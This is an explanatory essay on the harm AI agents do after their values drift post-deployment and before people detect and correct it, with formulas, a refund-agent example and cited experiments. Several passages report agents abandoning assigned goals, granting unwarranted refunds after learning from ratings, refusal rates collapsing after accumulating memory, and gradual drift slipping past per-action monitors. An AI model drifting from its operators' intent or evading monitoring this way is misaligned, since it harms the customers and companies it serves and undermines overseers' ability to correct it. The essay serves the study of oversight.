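# Harm done by autonomous AI agents before drift is detected and corrected

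## What drift is, and why the time before correction matters

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, send messages or move money. A company typically tests and approves an agent before putting it to work, and after that nobody looks at most of its individual steps. *Drift* is a change in the agent's values or dispositions after deployment, through further learning, stored memory or the agent's own reflection. *Value Drift*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, also applies the idea to humans, whose values can likewise shift with experience in ways nobody intended.

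A drifted agent keeps acting until someone notices and stops it. The harm it does in the meantime depends on how fast it acts, how long people take to detect the change and respond, how many copies of the agent change together, and how much of the harm people can undo afterwards. This is separate from how likely an agent is to drift, so even a rare kind of drift can do a lot of harm if nobody catches it for a month.

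### The terms, in one example

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a retailer. At release it follows company policy, which allows refunds within 30 days with a receipt. It also keeps notes on past cases and consults them in new ones. Customers rate each conversation and give high ratings when they get refunds, so over some weeks the notes fill up with cases in which giving a refund went well. The agent begins to accept receipts that are 35 days old, then claims with no receipt, and eventually it offers money to people who only asked where their parcel was. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated service agent that changed in much the same way.

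*Onset* is when the agent's behaviour starts to depart from what the company approved, here the first refund on a 35-day-old receipt. Suppose that happens on 1 March, and on 22 March an accountant comparing monthly totals works out that the agent itself has changed. Those 21 days are the *detection latency*, the time from onset until someone recognises that the agent has drifted. A supervisor who saw one odd refund on 5 March and put it down to a slip did not end the detection latency. Staff then take two more days to find out who may switch the agent off and what happens to payments already in the queue. Those two days are the *response time*, which runs from recognition until the agent has stopped acting. The *exposure interval* is the detection latency plus the response time, 23 days in all.

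Whether 23 days is tolerable depends on the limit someone sets for harm. Suppose the company can absorb €50,000 in wrong refunds and the agent gives away an extra €2,000 a day (a real agent would start lower and climb). The losses reach the limit after 25 days. This is the *correction window*, the longest exposure interval for which harm stays below the stated limit. Correction is adequate only if the exposure interval fits inside the window, as it does here with two days to spare. At €5,000 a day, the window would be ten days, and the same accountant working at the same speed would be 13 days late.

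### Drift and misalignment present at release

An agent can also be faulty from its first day. The refund agent might have learned to be too generous in training, from transcripts of unusually lenient customer service, and the pre-release tests might never have included a lost receipt. To the accountant, this would look the same as drift. A better test before release could have caught the generosity learned in training, but no such test could catch a tendency the agent did not yet have. Going back to the approved version fixes drift, at least for a while, but does not help if that version was already faulty.

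The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant to contrast a fixed model with one that keeps learning. Usually the developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour), has it evaluated and deploys it. The evaluators' report then holds until the next version, because users get the same model that the evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, the report goes out of date. In one scenario, users push back when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant's threshold for refusing moves a little each time, although nobody has attacked it. The scenario is hypothetical, and according to the essay, continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models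 as of January 2026.

Measurements of drift depend on the baseline. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, a 2026 study of values in simulated societies of language models, compared each simulated persona's values in its first two conversations with its values over its whole history. Under strict scoring, only 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the population ended up with a different spread of values from the one the researchers had assigned. A persona that missed its assigned profile from the first conversation onward would show no drift on this measure. An operator who uses an agent's first week as the standard of good behaviour could likewise miss problems that were present from the start.

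### How an agent changes after release

The most familiar way for an agent to drift is by learning from its tasks. During training, a developer can choose the examples and remove those that teach bad habits, but after deployment the refund agent learns from whatever cases customers bring, which nobody has selected for their effect on its character.

What an agent learns may end up in its weights or in its memory, the notes it consults. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes memory as the main place for such learning. One loop updates the stored knowledge and a second adjusts the rules for managing it, while the underlying model stays unchanged. The Oxford essay treats memory as a separate and milder problem, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That seems right about repair, but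 drift is still a concern because notes alone can change what an agent does. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen: repeated summarising can distort a fact a little at each pass, and stored routines can entrench a poor way of working. An agent that writes new notes from its old ones carries such errors forward. The paper's analysis is conceptual and includes no experiment.

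Reflection is a second route to drift. Long tasks require an agent to ask whether its intermediate goals are still worth pursuing, and it can apply the same reasoning to the goals it started with. The refund agent might conclude that the thirty-day rule exists to keep customers loyal, and then pursue loyalty directly instead of applying the rule. Replacing particular rules with a broad principle is sometimes an improvement. If the agent saves its conclusion, it will act on it in later sessions; otherwise the conclusion is lost when the session ends. Support for this route comes much more from argument than from measurement.

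Agents can also change each other. If several copies of an agent read and write the same notes, one copy's conclusion becomes an input for the rest, so many copies can end up repeating the same harm at once. Coding agents that all consult the same project file already do a simple version of this.

### What experiments have measured

The best-known test of goal drift puts an agent in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave the agent one goal in its standing instructions, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposite goal, profit, but never told it to change goals. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into goal-aligned stocks under this pressure than in a run without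 it. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

With plainly worded instructions, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their assigned goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Emphatic instructions to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift sharply. In a harder variant, the agent had to pursue the other goal for a while as a step toward its own, then return to its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least of the four, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 simulations of this variant. But after 64 steps on the other goal, the longest period tested, it failed to sell many of the wrong stocks it already held and scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. Across the models, drift through inaction tended to exceed drift through action. This makes oversight harder, because a transaction log doesn't record sales that never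 happened.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause. When they replaced the detour with filler text of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions explained little of it. When they filled the context (the text the model works from) with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of examples. They interpret this as the models copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive.

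*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any of them, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted. Each newer model then took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already gone wrong. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally carried the drift further. Some reasoning models stated the correct goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently stuck to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version of the handover, after a 32-step detour. The handover results are based on ten runs per condition and, in the pressure test, a single inherited record, but they are directly relevant to agents that take over one another's work.

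Whether either experiment shows drift in the full sense is debatable, because the weights stayed fixed and the agents kept no memory between sessions. When Arike and colleagues cleared the context but kept the portfolio as it was, drift no longer increased with the length of the detour. A change that a restart removes is shallow, but an agent can do a lot before anyone restarts it.

An agent's stored memories outlast a restart. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless notes about a user's private life would worsen an agent's professional work. They wrote 105 scenarios across seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each, an agent had to choose settings for a tool with no memory, with neutral personal notes, or with notes that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. One user's habit of skimming novels, for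 instance, has no bearing on whether to run a quick or a thorough check before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, 5% to 12% of critical settings switched to a worse value than the agent chose without memory when it had neutral notes, compared with 38% to 83% when it had notes that revealed a trait.

A follow-up on the 21 impatience scenarios varied how many of the notes were biased. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of degraded settings rose from 0.07 with no biased notes to 0.88 when a quarter were biased and 0.89 when all were. GPT-5.4's response was more proportional to the share of biased notes, rising from 0.07 to 0.31, which is lower than the 0.48 in the main results for the same model and trait. Drift therefore need not be slow in at least some models, because a handful of biased notes can cause it.

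These figures measure susceptibility, and Dabas and colleagues state explicitly that the figures don't show how often such drift occurs in ordinary use. An automated process had refined the scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. When the biased notes were paired with different tasks, so that they no longer shared vocabulary with the tool, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. When the models were free to ask the user a question before acting, they did so in 1% to 32% of trials, depending on the model.

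Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases that are even closer to the refund agent example, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models took the action that had earned good ratings, against the interests of the customer or the company, in more than 60% of cases with the record and in none without it. In a separate test, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repair. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves helped in both tests but did not restore the original behaviour in either.

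### The argument that gradual drift gives warning

There is a sensible argument that operators can tolerate drift. When values change gradually, they produce odd behaviour before they produce serious behaviour, so people who notice can step in. The refund agent accepts a receipt that is five days too old well before it gives money to people who never asked for any. Somebody notices the old receipts and restores an earlier copy of the notes before the drift goes further.

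In some studies, drift has been gradual or limited. When Shao and colleagues let models train on material they had generated themselves, and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined steadily enough that regular checks could have detected it. In *Drift No More?* (2025), a study of long conversations, departures from the user's original instructions levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal lowered that level.

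But this argument holds only if the change is slow compared with the interval between reviews, which is not always the case. Shao and colleagues also ran their simulated service agent for 100 rounds of customer contact, testing it every ten. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50, so a reviewer who checked it then would have found nothing wrong, but it had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. The exact round means little, because this was one model answering ten test questions at each check.

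Operators also have to be able to see the early signs. *Measuring What Persists* (2026), a study of agents that lose their assigned character over long sessions, notes that the loss has been present in the behaviour for a while before it shows up in qualitative scores. Once operators correct the drift they can see, any that remains may be invisible to them.

Even if the drift is slow and visible and the operators are competent, the argument establishes only that they will correct it, not how much harm the agent will do first. In the example above, the accountant received the warning and understood it, but by then the company had lost €42,000, and the losses would continue for two more days. When drift is gradual, early errors are small, which keeps the daily loss down, but people are also more likely to let small errors pass, which lengthens the detection latency. The net effect depends on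 the daily loss and detection latency for the particular agent.

### Three kinds of evidence

Few documented cases show an agent's values drifting in real use, so much of what follows draws on related cases. A case is not drift if the version the company approved would have done the same thing in the same situation.

*Drift after deployment* covers cases in which the agent demonstrably changed between approval and harm. Only these cases can show how drift begins, how quickly it proceeds and which signs come first. They include the memory experiments of Shao and Dabas and, with the reservation about fixed weights, the stock-trading tests. All of them are simulations, mostly with models from 2025 or early 2026. Nobody was auditing the agents' work, so the results don't show how long a real organisation would take to notice drift.

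The trained-in generosity in the earlier example is a case of *behaviour learned in training and noticed later*. Shao and colleagues give a known laboratory case, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated areas. When such behaviour appears in a product, it can show how long an unwanted disposition goes unnoticed among real users and how fast a developer responds. It can't show when drift begins or how fast it develops, because nothing changed after release. The detection times may not apply to drift either, because an agent that was always faulty has no earlier, better record to compare against.

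*Single errors by an unchanged agent* are the mistakes that any fallible system makes, such as misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong folder. They help in estimating damage because they can show an agent's action rate (how many actions it takes per unit of time), its blast radius (the accounts, records, systems or money that an action can reach) and the recoverability of the harm (the share that people can in practice undo). But they are likely to mislead about how long drift lasts before it is corrected, because people notice a deleted folder quickly, often within the hour, and the agent may never repeat the mistake. A refund agent that has drifted makes the same wrong payment every time a similar customer writes in, and the error can go unnoticed for longer because each payment on its own looks like good service.

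## How expected harm depends on speed, delay and reversibility

In the refund example, the agent gave away an extra €2,000 a day, and the company reached its loss limit after 25 days. The daily loss is the number of requests the agent decides, multiplied by the share it wrongly approves and the amount it pays out each time, for example 400 × 10% × €50. If customers return a fifth of the money when the company asks for it, the lasting loss is €1,600 a day, and the correction window grows from 25 days to a little over 31.

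The general form is:

> expected lasting harm = action rate × probability that an action is harmful × severity × (1 − recoverability), summed over the exposure interval

Severity here means the average damage from one harmful action, including damage to everything within its blast radius. If all four quantities stay constant, the sum is the expected harm per unit of time multiplied by the length of the exposure interval. In a drifting agent, at least one of them changes from day to day, so the harm has to be calculated for each day and then added up.

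Expected harm depends on reversibility because switching an agent off doesn't undo what it has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extreme AI failures, notes that stopping the source of a harm may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place. If people can fully reverse an action, it causes no lasting harm beyond the cost of repair, however often the agent repeats it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for how far to automate software work, ranks reversibility above every other property of an action because it "converts an error into a cost".

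### A version from bank regulation

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar expression from bank regulation in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the fraction of the debt it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action, the severity given harm, and the blast radius. Severity is the size of the harm times (1 − recoverability), and recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Slow detection therefore raises expected harm in two ways, because the agent takes more steps and people can repair less of what each step did.

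For the probability, they assume that every step has the same small chance *h* of being harmful. The chance that *T* steps in a row are all harmless is (1 − *h*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. If this probability is *P* after *T* steps, it is *P* × (2 − *P*) after 2*T* steps, so doubling the number of steps before a review can't more than double it. Each step adds a little less than the one before, because it adds to the probability only if all the earlier steps were harmless. They are therefore wrong to remark that doubling *T* raises the probability more than proportionally when *h* is small.

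Doubling the number of steps nearly doubles the chance of a harmful action only when *h*, the chance at each step, is small. In the paper's simulation, *h* is 0.004 for financial harm in normal operation, which gives a 4.7% chance in 12 steps and 9.2% in 24. When someone is attacking the agent, *h* is 0.18, and the chance rises only from 91% to 99%.

The second pair of numbers also shows that the simple identity doesn't account for repeated harmful actions. Under attack, the expected number of harmful actions doubles from about 2.2 to 4.3, while the probability of at least one barely changes. For an agent that stays in service for weeks, that probability is close to 1 almost from the start, so the operator can't use it to judge how much worse a month is than a day. Nagaraj and Lee correct for this in a later chapter. If harmful actions arrive at a steady average rate and the expected number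 over the period is *m*, expected harm is larger than the simple identity implies by a factor of *m* / (1 − e^−*m*). The factor is close to 1 when harmful actions are rare, 1.58 when the expected number is one, and about 29 when it is 29. Their general version adds up rate times reach over time and multiplies the total by average severity, which is the formula at the top of this section with the factors grouped differently.

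The assumption that *h* is constant is less secure. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to agents' failures at tasks. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute that a person would need for the task, the agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

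Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of success against task length can't show whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard ones makes the risk appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao used run data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In one release, the repeated runs are evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

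This work measures task failure, which is different from harm, so it doesn't measure *h* for harmful actions. It does show that a constant *h* is a simplifying assumption. If *h* rises as the agent works, doubling the number of steps can more than double the chance of harm. Drift that makes harmful actions more common raises *h* in this way.

### What happens when the agent gets faster

The effect of speed depends on what drives the drift. The cases below are calculated from the general formula, not taken from a study, and give only the number of harmful actions. If severity and recoverability stay constant, multiplying that number by severity and by (1 − recoverability) gives the lasting harm. The agent takes *r* actions an hour, and the exposure interval is *L* hours.

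In the simplest case, the agent changes once, at onset, and from then on a constant share *p* of its actions is harmful. The number of harmful actions is *p* × *r* × *L*, so doubling either the speed *r* or the delay *L* doubles the harm. This case would fit a sudden collapse like the one between rounds 50 and 60 in the simulated service agent that Shao and colleagues tested.

In the second case, the harmful share of actions starts at zero and grows by *k* every hour. After *L* hours it has reached *k* × *L*, and its average over that time is half as much, so the number of harmful actions is *k* × *r* × *L*² / 2, where *r* is the number of actions per hour. Harm is still proportional to speed, but doubling the delay now quadruples it. For example, if an agent performs 1,000 actions an hour and its harmful share rises by 0.01 percentage points an hour, the share is 0.24% after 24 hours and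 the agent has taken about 29 harmful actions. After 48 hours it has taken about 115.

In the third case, each action the agent takes adds a small amount *c* to the harmful share, for instance because the agent writes a note about every case it handles. After *r* × *L* actions, the share is *c* × *r* × *L*, and the number of harmful actions is *c* × *r*² × *L*² / 2. Here a faster agent does more damage per hour and also drifts faster. If the agent from the second case runs ten times as fast for 24 hours, it takes 288 harmful actions when drift depends on elapsed time and 2,880 when drift depends on the number of actions.

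| How the harmful share behaves | Harmful actions in *L* hours | 24 h at 1,000 an hour | 48 h at 1,000 an hour | 24 h at 10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.12% | *p r L* | 29 | 58 | 288 |
| Rises with clock time | *k r L*² / 2 | 29 | 115 | 288 |
| Rises with each action | *c r*² *L*² / 2 | 29 | 115 | 2,880 |

The last two rows show the same harm at the slower speed and differ only when the agent runs faster. An operator who has run the agent only at the slower speed therefore can't tell from the harm which row applies.

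Assuming that the share of harmful actions grows linearly is a simplification. The share can't exceed 100%, and once it levels off, harm again grows in proportion to speed and delay. If the share accelerates, harm grows faster than the linear assumption predicts. For example, if the share rises with the square of the number of actions, harm rises with the cube, so an agent running ten times as fast takes 1,000 times as many harmful actions in the same period.

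### Whether drift follows the clock or the actions

Most of the experiments measure drift over rounds or interactions. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems to attempt with a coding tool or, at lower cost, by reasoning unaided. Each model first worked through zero to five easy problems, on which the tool was a waste of money, and was then tested on hard ones. A small Qwen model given extra training to encourage tool use chose the tool on 57% of the hard problems after no easy ones, 41% after one and 17% after five. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59% to 45%.

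In this set-up, the model reads a record of its actions and rewards, so five easy problems should have the same effect whether it gets them in a minute or over a month. An agent that learns this way belongs in the third row of the table. Tool use didn't decline linearly, though. The Qwen model lost 16 percentage points after the first easy problem and about 5 after the fifth, while GPT-4.1-mini dropped by 11 points after the first and then stayed roughly level. For agents like these, a linear formula fitted to the first few rounds would overstate the later harm.

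*Agent Drift* (2026) suggests instead that drift accelerates. In its simulated workflows, a stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 points per 50 between the 300th and the 400th. A linear formula would understate the later harm in those workflows. These numbers are projections from a simulation, so the acceleration could reflect the simulation's design rather than how deployed agents behave.

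Some causes of drift depend on elapsed time. A developer might retrain an agent every night on the day's conversations, so that drift depends on the number of nights as well as the number of conversations. An agent that learns from customer ratings can learn only as fast as customers send them. Demand can also limit how often an agent acts. A refund agent that decides in one second instead of ten doesn't receive ten times as many requests, so once it has cleared any backlog, its extra speed doesn't increase the number of decisions it makes. Extra speed is most dangerous in agents that generate their own work, such as a coding agent that opens a new task whenever it finishes one, because outside demand doesn't limit how often they act.

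### When speed cancels out

Faster agents also produce evidence faster. If reviewers need to observe a fixed number of actions, *N*, for a statistical test to detect the drift, the detection latency is *N* / *r*. In the first case, the number of harmful actions before detection is then *p* × *N*, which doesn't depend on speed. Speed also makes no difference when drift depends on the number of actions taken. When drift depends on elapsed time, a faster agent does less harm before detection, because reviewers collect their sample before the agent has had time to change much.

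With *N* at 24,000 and a constant harmful share of 0.12%, the agent takes 29 harmful actions before detection at either speed, but at the higher speed it takes them in 2.4 hours instead of 24.

This result is fragile in two ways. First, a human reviewer who can read 1,000 actions an hour doesn't read faster when the agent works faster. If reading is the bottleneck, the delay stays at 24 hours and the full effect of speed returns. Second, automated monitors scale better than people, but a monitor that checks each action by itself could miss gradual drift at any speed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step.

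The other weak point is response time, which depends on how quickly people act. If staff need two hours to stop the agent after recognising the problem, the slower agent adds two or three harmful actions to its 29 and the faster one adds 24. As detection improves, a larger share of the remaining harm occurs during the response time.

### How the correction window shrinks

Solving the formulas for time gives the correction window for a stated limit. If the limit is *B* harmful actions and the harmful share is constant, the window is *B* / (*p* × *r*) hours, so an agent that is ten times faster must be corrected in a tenth of the time. If drift grows with elapsed time, the window is the square root of 2*B* / (*k* × *r*), which shrinks more slowly as speed increases. If drift grows with the number of actions, the agent reaches the limit after a fixed number of actions, so the window is again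 inversely proportional to speed.

Suppose the operator will tolerate 29 harmful actions. At 1,000 actions an hour, the agent reaches that limit in 24 hours, whether the harmful share of its actions is constant, drifts with the number of actions taken, or drifts with elapsed time. At 10,000 an hour, it takes 2.4 hours in the first two cases and about 7.6 hours in the third. At 100,000 an hour, it takes 14 minutes in the first two cases and 2.4 hours in the third. A daily review is therefore just in time at the lowest speed and too late at the two higher speeds in all three cases.

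In the third case, where drift follows actions, harm grows with the square of speed, but the window shrinks no faster than it does for a constant share. The window is the time until the agent reaches the limit, while the square describes how far harm goes past the limit if the review stays at 24 hours. At 10,000 actions an hour, harm has reached 100 times the tolerated amount by the time of that review.

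Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar race using an *escape time*, the time a drifting quantity needs to reach its permitted limit. Detection and reaction together must take less time than that. In their example, a trading agent's leverage is drifting and would reach its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds needs about 35 checks to detect the drift with confidence, and the reaction takes another 0.05 seconds, so the brake engages after about 3.6 seconds, when less than a fifth of the margin is gone. If the monitor checks every 30 seconds instead, the same 35 checks take more than 17 minutes, so the alarm comes long after the breach even though each check is just as accurate. These numbers, like all the parameters in their monograph, are illustrative.

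A single consequential action can happen too fast for anyone to react. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the review takes longer, people can't approve actions one by one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures based on reported incidents, found that in 54 of 60 cases, users regained control only after consequential actions had begun or finished. Agents work in a sequence of steps, so there could in principle have been a moment to intervene, but in these incidents it passed before anyone could use it. The taxonomy covers many kinds of failure, not drift in particular.

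### How delay uses up the chance of repair

Recoverability, treated so far as a fixed share, often depends on how old an action is when people find it. People can reverse many actions only within a limited period, called the *undo window*.

Suppose people can reverse only what the agent whose harmful share rises over time did in the previous eight hours. If they stop it and start repairs after 24 hours, the actions from the first 16 hours are permanent, including about 13 of the 29 harmful actions. With a constant harmful share, about 19 of the 29 would be permanent. Gradual drift leaves less permanent harm in this case because more of the harm is recent enough to repair.

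But the advantage shrinks as the delay grows. After 48 hours, 80 of the 115 harmful actions are permanent. Doubling the exposure interval from 24 hours quadruples the total number of harmful actions and multiplies the number of permanent ones by more than six. An exposure interval of less than eight hours leaves no lasting harm in this example. The formula treats speed of detection and ease of repair as separate factors, but an operator who improves one may also improve the other.

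### Why the average can mislead

Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, and it can be far from what actually happens. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 harmful actions cost €50 each and the remaining one costs €1 million. The average cost is then about €1,050, so an agent that takes 29 harmful actions in 24 hours has an expected harm of about €30,000. But the company would lose about €1,450 on roughly 97% of such days and more than €1 million on the other 3%.

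The correction window depends on which loss limit the company sets. If the limit is an expected loss of €50,000, the window is about 31 hours. If the company wants to keep the chance of a €1 million loss below 1%, it can tolerate only ten harmful actions, which the agent reaches after about 14 hours. Both limits are sensible, but a company that writes down only the first may not notice the risk of a large loss until one occurs. Past losses are a poor guide to this risk, because a company could easily go through 30 such episodes without a large loss.

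Nagaraj and Lee show that whether safeguards meet a loss limit can depend on how the loss is measured. They simulated 500,000 customer sessions with an agent that could occasionally make an irrevocable transfer, typically of about $80,000. With no safeguards, only 1% of sessions lost more than about $17,000, but the average loss in those sessions was about $166,000. As they added human review and better means of reversal, the loss exceeded by only 1% of sessions eventually fell below their $2,500 limit. The average loss in the worst 1% stayed above the limit because the safeguards made bad transfers less common but could not reduce the size of any one transfer.

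Expected harm also grows with volume, so a tolerance per action or per session means little without the action rate. In the same simulation, review alone could not push the chance of an unblocked catastrophic transfer below about 0.066% per session. That rate meets a limit of one in a thousand, but at a million sessions a year it comes to about 660 irrevocable transfers.

Even when no single action dominates, multiplying the average probability of harm by its average severity gives the right expected loss only if the two are uncorrelated. Banks use the term "wrong-way risk" for exposure that tends to grow as the borrower gets weaker. In the simulation, attacks occurred in 3% of sessions. An attack raised the chance of harm per step from 0.004 to 0.18, cut recoverability from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the reach of each action by 2.5. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838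 per session, while the true figure was $1,775, or 2.12 times as much. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, about 210 times the true expected loss, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

The trigger there is an attacker, and Nagaraj and Lee chose the sizes of the effects themselves, so the factor of 2.12 does not estimate the effect of drift. Drift could plausibly link the same quantities more gradually. As the refund agent becomes more generous, it might approve more wrong claims and pay more on each. Suppose the share of wrong approvals climbs steadily from zero to 10% over the exposure interval, while the average overpayment climbs from zero to €100. Multiplying the averages, 5% and €50, gives a loss of €2.50 per request. The actual average loss is €3.33, a third higher, because the large overpayments come when wrong approvals are most common. If the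 agent's notes also make its later decisions look better justified, so that the unrecoverable share climbs from zero to 100% over the same period, the loss is twice the product of the three averages. Doubling the exposure interval, with all three still climbing at the same pace, would then multiply the harm by 16, provided none of them reached its ceiling.

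## How fast and how independently current agents act

The action rate in the harm formula is the number of actions one agent takes in an hour multiplied by the number of agents running at once. How soon people notice a problem depends partly on how long an agent runs without a person stepping in and what share of its actions anyone reviews. Figures exist for all four quantities, but most come from software work, and many come from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

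### Actions per hour and agents at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Mint reported this figure in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing a company blog post that also said Anthropic's monitoring had analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. A billion decisions over the month's 744 hours is about 1.3 million an hour, or 45 per agent. This estimate is rough, because the true total is above a billion but may include decisions from other platforms, which would lower the rate per agent. Agents may also act much faster while they are working, since an agent waiting for a program to finish probably counts as running.

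One person could follow an agent that makes 45 decisions an hour, but people can't read all the decisions made by Anthropic's 30,000 agents. The action rate in the formula is 45 an hour if one agent drifts by itself, and 1.3 million an hour if the same cause affects all of them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go, for example, and have less to look up. Each action therefore completes more of the task, so an agent that takes few actions can still do severe harm with each one.

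### How long agents run unattended

The most detailed public data on how long agents run come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study used sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) made by customers' agents through Anthropic's public API. Only the Claude Code data show run length, because Anthropic can follow those sessions from start to finish but can't reliably link the API calls into sessions.

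The study measured turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

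Turn length is an imperfect measure of unsupervised time. A user may watch all 40 minutes of a long turn, or start a dozen short ones without reading any of the results. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, where someone is present to give instructions.

Agents can run for much longer when people let them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings for a combined 800 hours, or almost 90 hours each if they split the time evenly. This was a showcase, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

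### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete, though people often cite them as evidence of how long agents can work alone. METR runs agents on more than a hundred software tasks and times skilled people on most of them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time.

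*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It gave a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but it made that estimate before correcting its calculations in March. As of August 2026, the latest model in METR's tracker was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. Its horizon is at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

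Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this result as a finding that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, a reading METR explicitly warns against. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in four hours. Anthropic's usage study also distinguishes the time a task takes a person from the time an agent runs. It compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest 0.1% of turns.

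A time horizon therefore can't be used as a substitute for the exposure interval. It is still indirectly relevant, because people are likely to give agents bigger jobs as agents become able to finish them, and more work then accumulates before anyone looks at the result.

### How often people approve or interrupt

Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

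That seems plausible, but these interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch drift. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user can see these problems in the current task without knowing how the agent behaved a month ago.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but it may help less with drift, because an agent whose values have changed may have no doubts. For example, the refund agent wouldn't ask about payments that it had come to regard as good service because of its notes.

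In the sample of customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified a person where there was none, so these figures are upper bounds. A person can also be involved in a task without reading the particular action.

### What happens to human review when output grows

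Code review offers better evidence on this, because software companies record who reviewed what. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues usually read before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests they produced within a year.

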